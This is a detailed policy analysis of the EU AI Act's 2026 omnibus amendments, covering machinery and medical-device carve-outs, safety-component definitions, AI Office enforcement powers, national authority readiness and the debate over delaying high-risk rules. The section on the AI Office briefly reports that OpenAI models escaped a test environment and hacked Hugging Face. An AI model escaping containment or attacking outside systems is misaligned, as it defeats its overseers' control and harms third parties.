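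| Duties of a hospital that uses the pump | Required | None from the AI Act |
| Fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | National penalties under medical device law |

According to the European Parliament's summary, AI Act obligations "can be less stringent" for products already covered by their own safety laws. This would probably have made little difference to the pump's design, but the hospital would have lost its duties as a deployer.

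Other products would have lost more than medical devices once the AI Act's own provisions no longer applied. Medical device law is unusually demanding, whereas toy law requires much less of a company's internal procedures, so fewer safeguards would have remained. Product laws also deal mainly with health and safety. A talking toy that treats children differently because of their accents may not injure anyone, and it is unclear how far a requirement about bias would remain "relevant" under a law on toy safety.

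Parliament's text also had drafting problems. Five of the twelve amended laws were directives, which governments have to write into national law, so the AI requirements could have started at different times in different countries. Parliament also moved the 2009 toy directive to Section B but added the AI requirements to the 2025 regulation that replaces it, so toys sold under the older directive might have had no AI requirements.

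### What the Council and Parliament settled on

The Council's position left all twelve laws in Section A. This disagreement caused a round of talks to fail in late April, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026), an article on the German digital rights site Netzpolitik.

The compromise moved machinery to Section B and kept the other eleven laws in Section A. It also added a new definition of "safety component" and gave the Commission power to limit duplicated duties. Neither provision was in Parliament's March text or the Council's position.

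### The machinery exemption

Suppose a factory robot arm has an AI camera system that stops the arm when a worker comes too close. If the arm needs an outside assessment, the camera system is high-risk, but the AI Act's core requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which have to apply by 2 August 2028.

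Those acts must reflect both the core requirements and the AI Act's rules on quality management, log storage, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Parliament's March text would have carried over only the core requirements, so the final law's requirements for machinery are stricter than those Parliament voted for.

The final law carries a greater risk of delay than Parliament's text, which would have made the AI requirements part of machinery law automatically. Under the final law, this depends on the Commission finishing its delegated acts. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to such an act and can extend that by another two, so the Commission should adopt it by the start of April 2028 to allow for the full four months. Manufacturers will need to see the requirements well before then to design machines around them.

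*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection "is not dropped, it is relocated", but this will be true only once the delegated acts apply. If they are late, the omnibus does not return machinery to Section A in the meantime. The Machinery Regulation has some requirements of its own for machines that use machine learning, so a delay would leave only a partial gap.

Standards should be less of a problem, because until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act and get a presumption of conformity.

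Workers do seem to lose one protection, the employer's duty under Article 26 to inform them about high-risk systems. That duty no longer covers machinery, and the delegated acts don't have to replace it. An office worker whose promotion depends on an AI score will therefore have a right under the Act that a factory worker next to a robot arm won't have. Workplace safety law gives factory workers other rights to information about risks, but none specific to AI.

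### Limiting duplicated duties elsewhere

For the eleven laws still in Section A, the new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific AI Act duties. It can do so only if the product's own law gives at least as much protection on the same point and the limit does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission can limit most of the provider's duties, from risk management to record-keeping, but not the duties of deployers or the rules on reporting incidents.

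For the insulin pump, quality management is a likely candidate because medical device law already requires a thorough system. The duty to examine training data for bias is much less likely. A clinical evaluation may show that the software gives some patients the wrong dose, but it does not establish how the maker should select and check its training data.

The Commission must adopt these delegated acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties begin. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The wording is slightly odd, because duties "may be limited" but the Commission "shall adopt" the acts. It does not cover the case where the Commission finds little duplication between the laws.

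The Commission's guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws, due one day earlier, are meant to explain how a company can use one risk system or one quality system for both. Good guidelines might remove much of the burden without removing any duties, but the Commission has to decide which duties to limit before anyone has had time to use the guidelines.

A high-risk AI system that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the omnibus repeats it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

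### What counts as a safety component

A product part that uses AI is high-risk under Annex I only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. The original Act defined safety components as those that fulfil a "safety function" or whose failure endangers people or property. It did not define "safety function", so it could be unclear whether almost any AI in a lift or a machine counted as a safety component.

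Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Under Article 6(1a), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of comfort, efficiency, automation, user assistance or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)).

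| Component | Safety component? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI camera that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger | Yes, because its purpose is to prevent injury | High-risk, with the AI Act applying directly |
| AI setting that adjusts a lift's lighting and music to passengers' preferences | No, because it only provides comfort | No high-risk duties |
| AI emergency stop that halts a press when a hand comes near | Yes, because its purpose is to prevent injury | High-risk if the press needs an outside assessment, with requirements through machinery law |

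An ordinary red emergency button is not an AI system, so the question arises only when AI decides when to stop the machine.

AI systems that affect both comfort and safety are harder to classify. Suppose an AI system decides how long lift doors stay open, in order to shorten waiting times. If it could close the doors on a slow passenger, it is a safety component even though its purpose is efficiency. If a separate sensor always stops the doors, a failure of the timing system might only annoy people, and the system would probably not count as high-risk. The classification can therefore depend on the rest of the lift, which the supplier of the timing software may not control.

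The definition is narrower than before, but probably not by much. A provider can't change what happens when its system fails by calling the system a convenience feature. The change mainly helps makers of harmless features, who no longer have to worry about the vague phrase "safety function".

Article 6(1c) creates a clearer exemption. If a product needs an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, that assessment no longer makes its AI high-risk. For example, if a wireless smoke alarm needs an assessment only because of its radio signal, its AI could be essential to safety and still not count as high-risk by this route.

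### The argument over the carve-out

Industry's best argument was the Commission's own separate proposal to move medical devices to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE said this "confirms what industry has long argued" and asked for the same treatment for comparable products. Kokalari had pushed for the same change in Parliament.

A more general argument for the change comes from the Draghi report. As the European Parliamentary Research Service summarises it, overlapping rules raise compliance costs and make it harder for new companies to enter a market. Sector authorities also know their products, so an official who has spent years assessing insulin pumps is better placed to judge a dosing error than one who mostly deals with hiring software.

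But the AI Act already uses the sector's own assessment procedure for products in Section A, so that expertise is not lost when the Act applies directly. The cost argument also has a weakness. If the product laws end up with equivalent AI requirements, companies save only on duplicated paperwork, much of which they could already combine. Larger savings would probably mean weaker requirements. The Commission's savings estimate for the omnibus can't be used to judge these savings, because the Commission's bill did not change the two lists in Annex I.

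Separate rules could even add costs. Under Parliament's text, a company that sells the same AI camera for lifts, toys and factory robots would have had to follow three product laws, each with its own delegated acts. Parliament seems to have seen this problem, because it asked for consistent application across sectors in a recital. Large manufacturers that make only one kind of product would have gained the most from the change, and suppliers of general-purpose components the least.

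BEUC, the European consumer organisation, opposed even the smaller carve-out in the final deal. According to Köver, BEUC complained that machinery would fall outside AI supervision even though people could be hurt if it failed. The objection extends beyond factories because the Machinery Regulation also covers consumer products such as robot lawnmowers. Supporters of the deal can reply that machinery law has its own inspectors and that the Commission must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. That is a fair answer for the period after August 2028 if the delegated acts are ready.

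BEUC also thought the Commission could use its new power to deregulate further, by taking more AI systems out of the Act without a new law. This overstates what Article 2(13) allows. The Commission can limit particular duties where another law gives equivalent protection, but it cannot remove a whole product from the Act. The concern about procedure is more justified, because a new law would need the approval of both Parliament and the Council, whereas they would have to find a majority to block a delegated act. Whether protection is equivalent is also a matter of judgement, particularly when one law protects patients from injury and the other protects people from discrimination.

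The compromise may not last for medical devices. The omnibus kept them in Section A, but the Commission's separate proposal would move them to Section B. If Parliament and the Council accept it, the pump's maker could prepare to follow the AI Act directly and then find that the requirements have moved to medical device law.

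## Who enforces the rules, and what national authorities warned

National authorities do most of the enforcement under the AI Act, but in March 2026 many countries had not finished setting theirs up. The omnibus moves part of the work to the AI Office, which Parliament broadly supported in its March position.

### Enforcement as the Act designed it

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for members of Parliament, describes a hybrid enforcement system in which national authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Each country needs a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess systems before sale, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market.

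Market surveillance authorities can examine a provider's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. A country with several authorities must choose one as its single point of contact.

Separate bodies, including ombudsmen, data protection authorities and equality bodies, protect fundamental rights. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) acts as the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions.

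Countries have organised enforcement differently. In Cyprus one commissioner does everything, while Ireland divides market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute.

### How many countries were ready

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, and that many had announced nothing or had not put their choices into law.

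| Date | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | Progress towards the deadline | Most countries behind schedule |
| March 2026 | Contact points on the Commission's list | 8 of 27 |
| 17 June 2026 | Countries with both kinds of authority | 9 of 27 |

The last two figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that one more country finished in the spring. The eight contact points on the Commission's page include three whose national decisions are still pending. The page has no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, which the Future of Life Institute counts as finished. Only five countries appear in both counts: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia.

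Of the other 18 countries in the June count, 12 had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had neither authority, more than ten months after the deadline.

Germany's upper house has since cleared the law that makes the Federal Network Agency the main supervisor, according to *KI-MIG*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies. The association now wants the agency to build up its capacity quickly.

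A country that has named its authorities may still not be ready to take complaints. A Danish law designated three market surveillance authorities in August 2025, but a year later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor or complaint route. The law may not have covered the transparency rules that took effect four days before the article was published.

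### What the authorities warned about

Among national supervisors, data protection authorities gave the clearest warning in 2026. Some had a direct interest in the outcome because they are also market surveillance authorities under the AI Act, as in Denmark and Malta, or would become them under draft laws, as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

National data protection authorities acted jointly through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which wrote its January opinion on the omnibus with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that dropping the registration of exempt systems would "significantly undermine accountability" and tempt providers to claim exemptions they did not deserve. They supported an EU-level sandbox but wanted data protection authorities to supervise its use of personal data.

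The EDPB and EDPS were concerned that supervisory powers were unclear. They asked for the law's articles to define which systems built on general-purpose models the AI Office would supervise. They also wanted this supervision not to overlap with the EDPS's independent supervision of EU institutions, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation*. They requested an advisory role on the EU sandbox and observer status on the AI Board for the EDPB, and so for the national authorities. MediaLaws' *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* also interprets the opinion as calling for stronger guarantees of independence and transparency at the AI Office.

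The authorities got part of what they wanted. The final law keeps registration and defines the AI Office's jurisdiction in some detail. But the new article on jurisdiction does not mention systems used by EU institutions. Their exclusion appears in recital 31, which relies on an older article of the Act. The omnibus also did not change the AI Board's membership, so the EDPB did not get the seat it wanted.

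Governments, which have to fund the national authorities, worried more about time. In its February comments to the Council of the European Union, Ireland asked other member states to consider a German suggestion to extend the deadline for setting up national supervision, or to have the Commission wait before acting against countries that were late. Ireland had already designated its 15 bodies, so other countries had more to gain from the extra time. The final law did not extend the deadline, and the Commission can still start infringement proceedings against a country that missed it.

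### What moved to the AI Office

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The Commission proposed to make the AI Office responsible for these systems and for any AI built into a very large online platform or search engine designated under the DSA.

According to the European Parliament's summary, its March position put the AI Office in charge of overseeing platform AI systems but still let the platform's home country act if the Commission had not opened a case.

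The final Article 75 in the EU's amending regulation drops the fallback and makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for both groups. It also covers cases where different companies in the same corporate group developed the model and the system. Otherwise, a company could have changed its supervisor by moving its chatbot to a subsidiary.

For systems built on a group's own model, the law has four exceptions, which leave supervision to national authorities:

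- AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I
- AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids
- AI for the administration of justice
- AI provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions

None of the exceptions applies to AI built into a very large platform or search engine.

| System | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| Hiring tool that runs on an unrelated company's model | National authority |
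| Hiring tool built on the provider's own general-purpose model | AI Office |
| Insulin pump software built on the maker's own general-purpose model | National authority |
| System that recommends posts on a very large platform | AI Office |
| System that an EU agency builds for its own use | EDPS |

The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. An employer that uses the second hiring tool in the table therefore remains under its national authority. That authority can investigate if it suspects that the employer is ignoring the tool's instructions, but if it suspects that the tool itself discriminates, it has to ask the AI Office to look into the provider.

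### Inspections, commitments and fines

The AI Office has the same general powers as a national market surveillance authority, and Articles 75a to 75d add detailed rules for using them. It can start with a simple request for information. A company may refuse to answer, but it can be fined for giving a false answer. If the Office issues a formal decision, the company must answer.

AI Office officials can also enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot see the AI Office's file or question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision is legal.

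A company under investigation can offer commitments, which are promises to change its system or its conduct. If the AI Office accepts them, they become binding and the case closes. The office can reopen the case if the company breaks its promises, the facts change or the company gave false information. Commitments may fix a problem faster than a dispute over a fine, but the case ends without a finding that the company broke the law.

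Otherwise, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding there was a breach. It can then order changes and impose a fine. To make a company obey, it can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The law's wording here is clumsy, but the natural reading is that a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million for each day of delay.

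The AI Office must notify a country's authority before it takes a system off that country's market. It must also publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and fines. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines.

### A chatbot on a large social platform

Suppose a very large social platform with its European base in Ireland builds a chatbot into its service, using a model from its parent company. Austrian users complain that the chatbot pretends to be human, which would breach a transparency duty that has applied since August.

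The AI Office is responsible for the chatbot because it is part of a very large platform and because its model comes from the same group. The first reason would be enough even if the platform rented its model from another company. If an Austrian shop used the chatbot to answer customers, Austrian authorities would still supervise the shop's own conduct.

Users can complain directly to the AI Office through an online tool, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A national authority cannot itself investigate the provider. It must send a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact, naming the company, the facts and the rules the company may have broken. In June, Austria had no market surveillance authority to make such a request.

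The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. Parliament's text would have let the Irish authority open its own case in the meantime. Under the final law, the authority can only make a request like everyone else, and Article 75 gives it no further step if the AI Office refuses.

If the AI Office takes the case, under recital 32 it should first look at the risk assessments, safeguards and audits that the DSA requires of the platform. These may not help much, since X's risk reports never mentioned Grok. Under the same recital, the authorities may use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees. The Commission could therefore have to ask again under the AI Act for documents about a chatbot that it already holds from a DSA investigation.

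ChatGPT is now in a similar position because the Commission has designated it a very large search engine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who wants the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments. This would be sensible for any chatbot that both teams supervise, though the limit on sharing information could hinder it.

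### A police force's face-matching system

A national police force uses software that compares a suspect's photo with a database of faces. Who supervises it depends on who built it.

| Who built the software | Supervisor of the provider | Supervisor of the police's use |
|---|---|---|
| The police force itself | National authority | National authority |
| A specialist company, without a general-purpose model | National authority | National authority |
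| A company using its own general-purpose model | AI Office, on a plain reading | National authority |

The third case is awkward because the policing exception covers systems that police forces provide, not those they buy. The software company would therefore answer to the AI Office, while the police would answer to a national authority for how they used the software. If the AI Office needed access to police data, the national authority would have to assist it.

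The exception is also badly drafted. It applies to police forces, border authorities and financial institutions "insofar as" their systems fall under Article 74(6), which is about supervising banks and other financial institutions. Read literally, this condition might exclude almost all police systems from the exception. The legislators presumably meant it to apply only to financial institutions.

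Article 74(8) of the original Act requires the national supervisor for police use of AI to be a data protection authority or another body that meets equivalent conditions. This matters because an ordinary product inspectorate might report to the same ministry as the police, or have little experience of challenging them.

At present the authority could enforce little beyond the Act's bans, such as the limits on live face recognition in public places. The high-risk duties start in December 2027, and systems the police already have need not comply until August 2030 unless they are changed.

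### Is the AI Office up to it?

The Commission argues that central supervision would avoid waste, because it already supervises the models and the large platforms, and national authorities would have to learn about the same systems separately. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission estimates that national authorities would together need 117 full-time staff for the work. The Commission also estimated that moving the work to Brussels would save 62 officials, which implies that the AI Office would need about 55.

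A central supervisor is also better than a missing national one, and it gives a company that offers one chatbot across the EU a single interpretation of the rules. However, the transfer does not improve supervision of most hiring tools, medical devices and other systems that stay with national authorities, whether or not those authorities are ready.

The main doubt about the AI Office is its size. The figure of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) covers only the unit that evaluates advanced models, though the headline suggests it covers the whole AI Office. Uuk reports that the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people by late September. These specialists mainly deal with the risks of advanced models, so they should not all be counted towards the 55 officials needed for chatbots and platform systems. Eight think tanks have asked the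 Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), an item on a Czech technology site.

In March, Parliament called for enough staff with a deep understanding of AI. The final law requires "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. The AI Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but only after it has found the breach. Fines go into the general EU budget.

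The AI Office has started to use its powers over models. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, Uuk reports. In one incident in July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the original Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and Axel Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The criticism is a little harsh, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

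The AI Office's independence would remain in question even with more staff. National market surveillance authorities must act independently and without bias, while the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI companies and negotiates with Washington. According to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises, the commissioners had not yet decided whether to step up AI regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical downsides. In *AI Act Omnibus*, Szczepanski (2026) described doubts in Parliament in February about giving the Commission more control over market surveillance, and even resistance to it.

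Parliament's own text might have made this worse by requiring the AI Office to promote innovation and competitiveness as well as fundamental rights when enforcing the Act. The final articles on the AI Office omit that requirement, but they do not make the office independent of the Commission. Court review protects companies from unfair decisions, but it is less useful to a national authority whose complaint the AI Office refuses to act on. The office must give that authority its reasons, but the law does not require it to publish them.

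A single supervisor still seems better for a chatbot that works the same way in 27 countries. Parliament's fallback would have been a useful safeguard against inaction, but it would have left platforms somewhat unsure which authority might open a case.

### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

The omnibus also changed how equality bodies and similar authorities get information about AI systems. For high-risk uses in Annex III, the original Article 77 let them request documents that companies kept under the Act. They now have to go through the market surveillance authority, which must, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay.

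The new right is broader in some ways. It covers information as well as documents, and Article 77(1) no longer limits it to Annex III systems. The material must be in accessible language and a machine-readable format. The two kinds of authority must also cooperate.

For example, if someone complains that the police software wrongly matched their face because of their skin colour, an equality body could ask the market surveillance authority for the system's test results. An official who understands the technical file could help the equality body find the right documents. For the social platform's chatbot, the request would probably go to the AI Office, which acts as the market surveillance authority in that case.

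The drawback is that the equality body now depends on another authority, which may be slow or may not exist. All 27 member states had named their fundamental rights bodies by June, according to the Future of Life Institute. In the six countries without a market surveillance authority, all 62 of these bodies, including 20 in Belgium and 19 in Austria, had no national authority to send requests to.

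## The case against the delay and the case for it

The missing authorities were one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Digital rights groups, consumer organisations and trade unions wanted the EU to finish its preparations instead of changing the law.

### The campaign

Opponents of the delay began campaigning before the Commission proposed it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, published its *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) in July, when companies were asking for a two-year pause. European Civic Forum's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025) followed on 13 November, six days before the Commission's proposal. It had 127 signatories, and the later version from EDRi (2025) has 133, including Amnesty International, the Chaos Computer Club and the Austrian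 Trade Union Federation. The signatories asked the Commission to stop reopening its digital laws, enforce the existing ones and involve the public properly. The November letter covered the whole digital package and relied partly on reports of what the Commission would propose, so it touched only briefly on the AI Act's timetable.

After the bill was published, the European Trade Union Confederation demanded its withdrawal in *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* (2025). On 5 February 2026, the consumer organisation BEUC made the most detailed case against the delay in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The same month, about 60 organisations and academics signed the European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators*, which dealt only with keeping the registration of exempt systems. They said that without registration,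 nobody would notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six.

In the spring the debate turned to Parliament's plan for AI in products. On 11 March a group of AI safety organisations and experts, some of whom were helping to write the Act's standards, warned against softer rules for these products, according to MLex's *Safety bodies, experts warn against softening EU AI Act's overlap* (2026). On 8 April, 32 organisations and two individual experts made the same argument in HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). HOPE is the European hospital federation, and the other signatories included doctors, consumer groups, the think tank Pour Demain, which works on AI safety, and the German testing association TÜV-Verband. Testing companies earn money from assessing products, so they also had a commercial interest.

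A week later, in an open letter from EDRi (2026), 41 organisations asked the legislators to reject the entire bill. On 6 May, the day before the final deal, industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions with seven million members, wrote to Kokalari. In its letter, *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), the federation asked what "concrete evidence" she had that the AI Act overburdened machinery makers.

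Some groups signed several of the letters, so adding up the signatures would exaggerate the size of the movement. Access Now, EDRi and the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, for instance, signed the November letter, the February letter and both April letters. They also signed a joint paper in June, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), in which nine groups asked MEPs to reject the deal. Parliament passed the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Most ECR and Patriots members, who had wanted lighter rules, abstained, so few of the abstentions were a success for the campaign.

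The campaigners got part of what they wanted on registration and on products. After the deal, BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* called it "good news" that medical devices and toys would stay under the Act. But the campaigners never came close to stopping the delay, because Parliament and the Council had both backed the same dates by the end of March.

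### What the critics thought of the nudifier ban

On the day of the March vote, BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026) "cautiously" welcomed the ban. EDRi and eight other groups were more critical in their June paper. They called the harms "real and severe" but thought legislators had rushed the ban into the wrong bill, since Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for an annual review of banned practices. They also feared that companies would respond by blocking lawful adult content, sexual health information and the work of consenting sex workers. They suspected that the ban was making a deregulatory package look better than it was, while the EU ignored other gaps, such as emotion recognition in policing and the export of AI systems that are illegal to sell in the EU.

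The fear of over-blocking is reasonable, as explained earlier. The procedural objection is weaker, because the Commission had already missed its first annual review, and a review can only lead to another proposal that Parliament and the Council must adopt. The groups also complained that the ban focuses on whether a person is identifiable when the real issue is consent. The final text requires both an identifiable person and the absence of that person's explicit consent, so it is unclear what they thought was missing. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance put the point more precisely when she worried that the word "identifiable" could create loopholes in enforcement, Köver reports.

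Opposing the bill did not mean opposing the ban. AlgorithmWatch signed the June paper even though it had supported a ban during the negotiations.

### Sixteen more months without safeguards

The main argument against the delay is that it leaves people exposed to faulty AI systems for sixteen months longer. Employers, benefit offices, police forces and border authorities already use AI to help make decisions about people. Some of these systems make mistakes or discriminate, and the people affected usually can't tell. The AI Act's high-risk rules would require providers to look for such faults before sale and users to supervise the results.

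The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a well-documented example of the harm they have in mind. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to choose which benefit applications to check for fraud and error. One of its risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed high-scoring applications but received no explanation of why the model had flagged them, according to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation *Xenophobic Machines*. In the wider scandal, the administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell into serious debt. The government resigned over it in January 2021, and the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data.

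The Act's rules on examining data for bias and on human oversight target roughly these failures. They would not have prevented the whole scandal, since much of the damage came from a harsh policy of reclaiming entire benefits over small errors. Existing law eventually punished the discrimination, but years after the families had lost their money.

The delay could affect some systems for much longer than sixteen months and others not at all. The original timetable already gave public authorities until 2030 to bring existing systems into compliance, unless the design changed significantly, so the delay often changes nothing for a system such as a benefits model already in use on 2 August 2026. But a hiring tool that a company launches during the delay may stay exempt permanently. BEUC (2026) opposed both the delay and this longer exemption.

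### The reply that the rules would not have worked yet

Parliament supported the delay because key standards might not be ready by August 2026, according to its account of the committee vote. Kokalari added that companies needed "clarity on whether they are high risk or not". Both points reflect a worry that, without standards or working authorities, the rules would have applied unevenly across providers and countries. Some independent observers agreed. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE considered the extension reasonable, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

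EDRi replied that the EU should have dealt with these problems through guidance and properly funded authorities. That was good advice for 2024, but following it in November 2025 could not have produced a full set of standards in nine months. The July 2025 letter called industry "mainly responsible" for delaying the standards, and BEUC repeated this criticism in February. If this is right, companies benefited from a delay they had helped to cause.

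BEUC's better argument was about duties that need no technical standard. An employer, for example, can tell applicants that a machine is ranking them without one. BEUC wanted the labelling rules and people's right to an explanation of AI-based decisions to start on the original date, whatever happened to the rest. The final law kept that date for most of the general transparency rules, but not for the employer's duty to inform applicants about a high-risk tool. The right to an explanation also formally kept its date, but it applies only when a system counts as high-risk, so it has little effect until December 2027.

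Splitting the duties in this way would probably have been a better compromise than postponing them all. One objection is that the Commission had not finished its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. That is a difficulty for borderline tools, but hardly for one that ranks CVs. The European Commission (2026) itself wrote in its July reply to the EU's Economic and Social Committee that AI for recruitment should be high-risk because it "may materially affect individuals' rights and opportunities".

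### The reply that the duties survive

Supporters also argued that the EU was changing little besides the date. After the deal was reached, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* promised easier implementation "while maintaining its benefits for European society, safety and fundamental rights". *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, similarly found that the original bill left the risk categories and substantive obligations as they were and mainly adjusted timing and procedure.

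This is largely true for a hiring tool that has to comply in December 2027, though that doesn't help an applicant turned down before then. It is less true of the package as a whole, which weakened the duty to train staff and moved machinery to a different law.

### Reopening a law before it applies

The June paper was at least as concerned about the precedent. It described a pattern in which companies call a safeguard a burden, ask for "targeted" simplification, and then push for delays and exemptions. If this works, putting a law into effect becomes a "second legislative arena", where a company that lost the first argument can try again. The paper expected the same approach in the separate data protection bill and in the "digital fitness check", the Commission's wider review of EU digital law. EDRi also argued that any political majority can use the same shortcut to reopen any other law,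 which should concern even people who like this bill.

Events during the negotiations partly support the critics of the delay. The Commission's bill did not change the AI Act's lists of product laws, but four months later Parliament voted to take twelve of those laws out of the Act's direct reach. Reopening the Act gave its opponents a chance to ask for more, but it also let Parliament add the nudifier ban, which made the law stricter.

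Refusing on principle to change the law would also have caused a problem, because the EU would have enforced a deadline without having supplied the standards for it. The objection about precedent is stronger against the parts of the bill that had no August deadline, such as the relief for mid-caps.

BEUC's fallback position was that any extension should be unconditional, limited in time and non-renewable. The fixed dates meet the first two requirements, but no law could really meet the third, because legislators can always amend it again.

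### Companies that had prepared

BEUC also warned that the bill would undermine the work of businesses that had prepared on time. That work could be expensive. In the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), published just before the March vote by CECIMO, the European machine tool association, business groups estimated that a high-risk system could cost an SME up to €319,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year after that.

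A hiring-tool provider that spent these amounts to be ready for August 2026 would be at a disadvantage to a rival that did nothing. Over the sixteen months of delay, the rival would save up to €200,000 in running costs and could spend the other €319,000 on its product. If it launched before December 2027 and didn't change the design afterwards, it might never have to pay either amount.

This is a fair complaint, though these figures probably overstate the loss. The careful provider can advertise its testing to employers, who still face discrimination claims if the tool is biased, and it will have less to do in 2027. It might also have had to redo some of its early work once the standards appeared. BEUC counted the TIC Council among the industry opponents of a pause, but the council represents testing and certification companies, which sell compliance services. Its opposition therefore does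 not show how many AI providers were ready or felt cheated.

### No impact assessment

Almost every group in the campaign complained that the Commission had not done an impact assessment. The Commission's own guidelines require one whenever it has a choice between policy options, according to a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing. In September 2025, according to the same briefing, Parliament urged the Commission to prepare assessments for all its legislative proposals. A large majority of its members still backed this bill six months later, although it had no assessment.

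ETUC also cited a finding of maladministration that the European Ombudswoman had issued the day before ETUC's statement. The finding concerned how the Commission had prepared earlier proposals on corporate sustainability, farm policy and migrant smuggling. It makes the complaint about the AI bill more plausible, but it did not cover that bill.

The Commission's reply that the changes were technical does not fit the choice of start date. The urgency was real, but it justified haste only in changing the dates. The critics are right about procedure, but the delay was not necessarily a mistake, because an impact assessment might well have supported it. The nudifier ban, which far fewer people opposed, had none either.

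The business groups behind the CECIMO statement also objected to combining the postponement with other changes. They asked for a short, separate bill to postpone the deadlines, as the EU had done with its sustainability rules, so that the rest could be negotiated without an August deadline. Digital rights groups would still have opposed the postponement, but a separate bill would have removed one of their best objections, that unrelated changes were being rushed through to meet the deadline.

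### Those who found the reform too small

Most of industry welcomed the delay and asked for more:

- CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, wanted "bolder" action. It asked for a higher computing threshold before a model counts as a "systemic risk", Euronews reported in November 2025, and later for another six months to start marking AI-generated content.
- The German industry federation BDI wanted to postpone both the marking obligation and the deployer's duty to label deepfakes by twelve months.
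- The business groups behind the CECIMO statement warned of a "missed opportunity" unless every product with its own safety law moved out of the Act's direct scope.
- The European Digital SME Alliance called the bill a step forward but doubted that simplification alone would make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. It wanted public buyers to favour European suppliers.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo made the argument in its most general form in September. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and had thought that the talk of "simplification" and "burden reduction" meant Brussels was finally listening to Draghi. Instead, Raposo found the changes "more cosmetic than real", and concluded that Brussels had only bought itself time. (She puts the delay for Annex III systems at seventeen months, but it is sixteen.)

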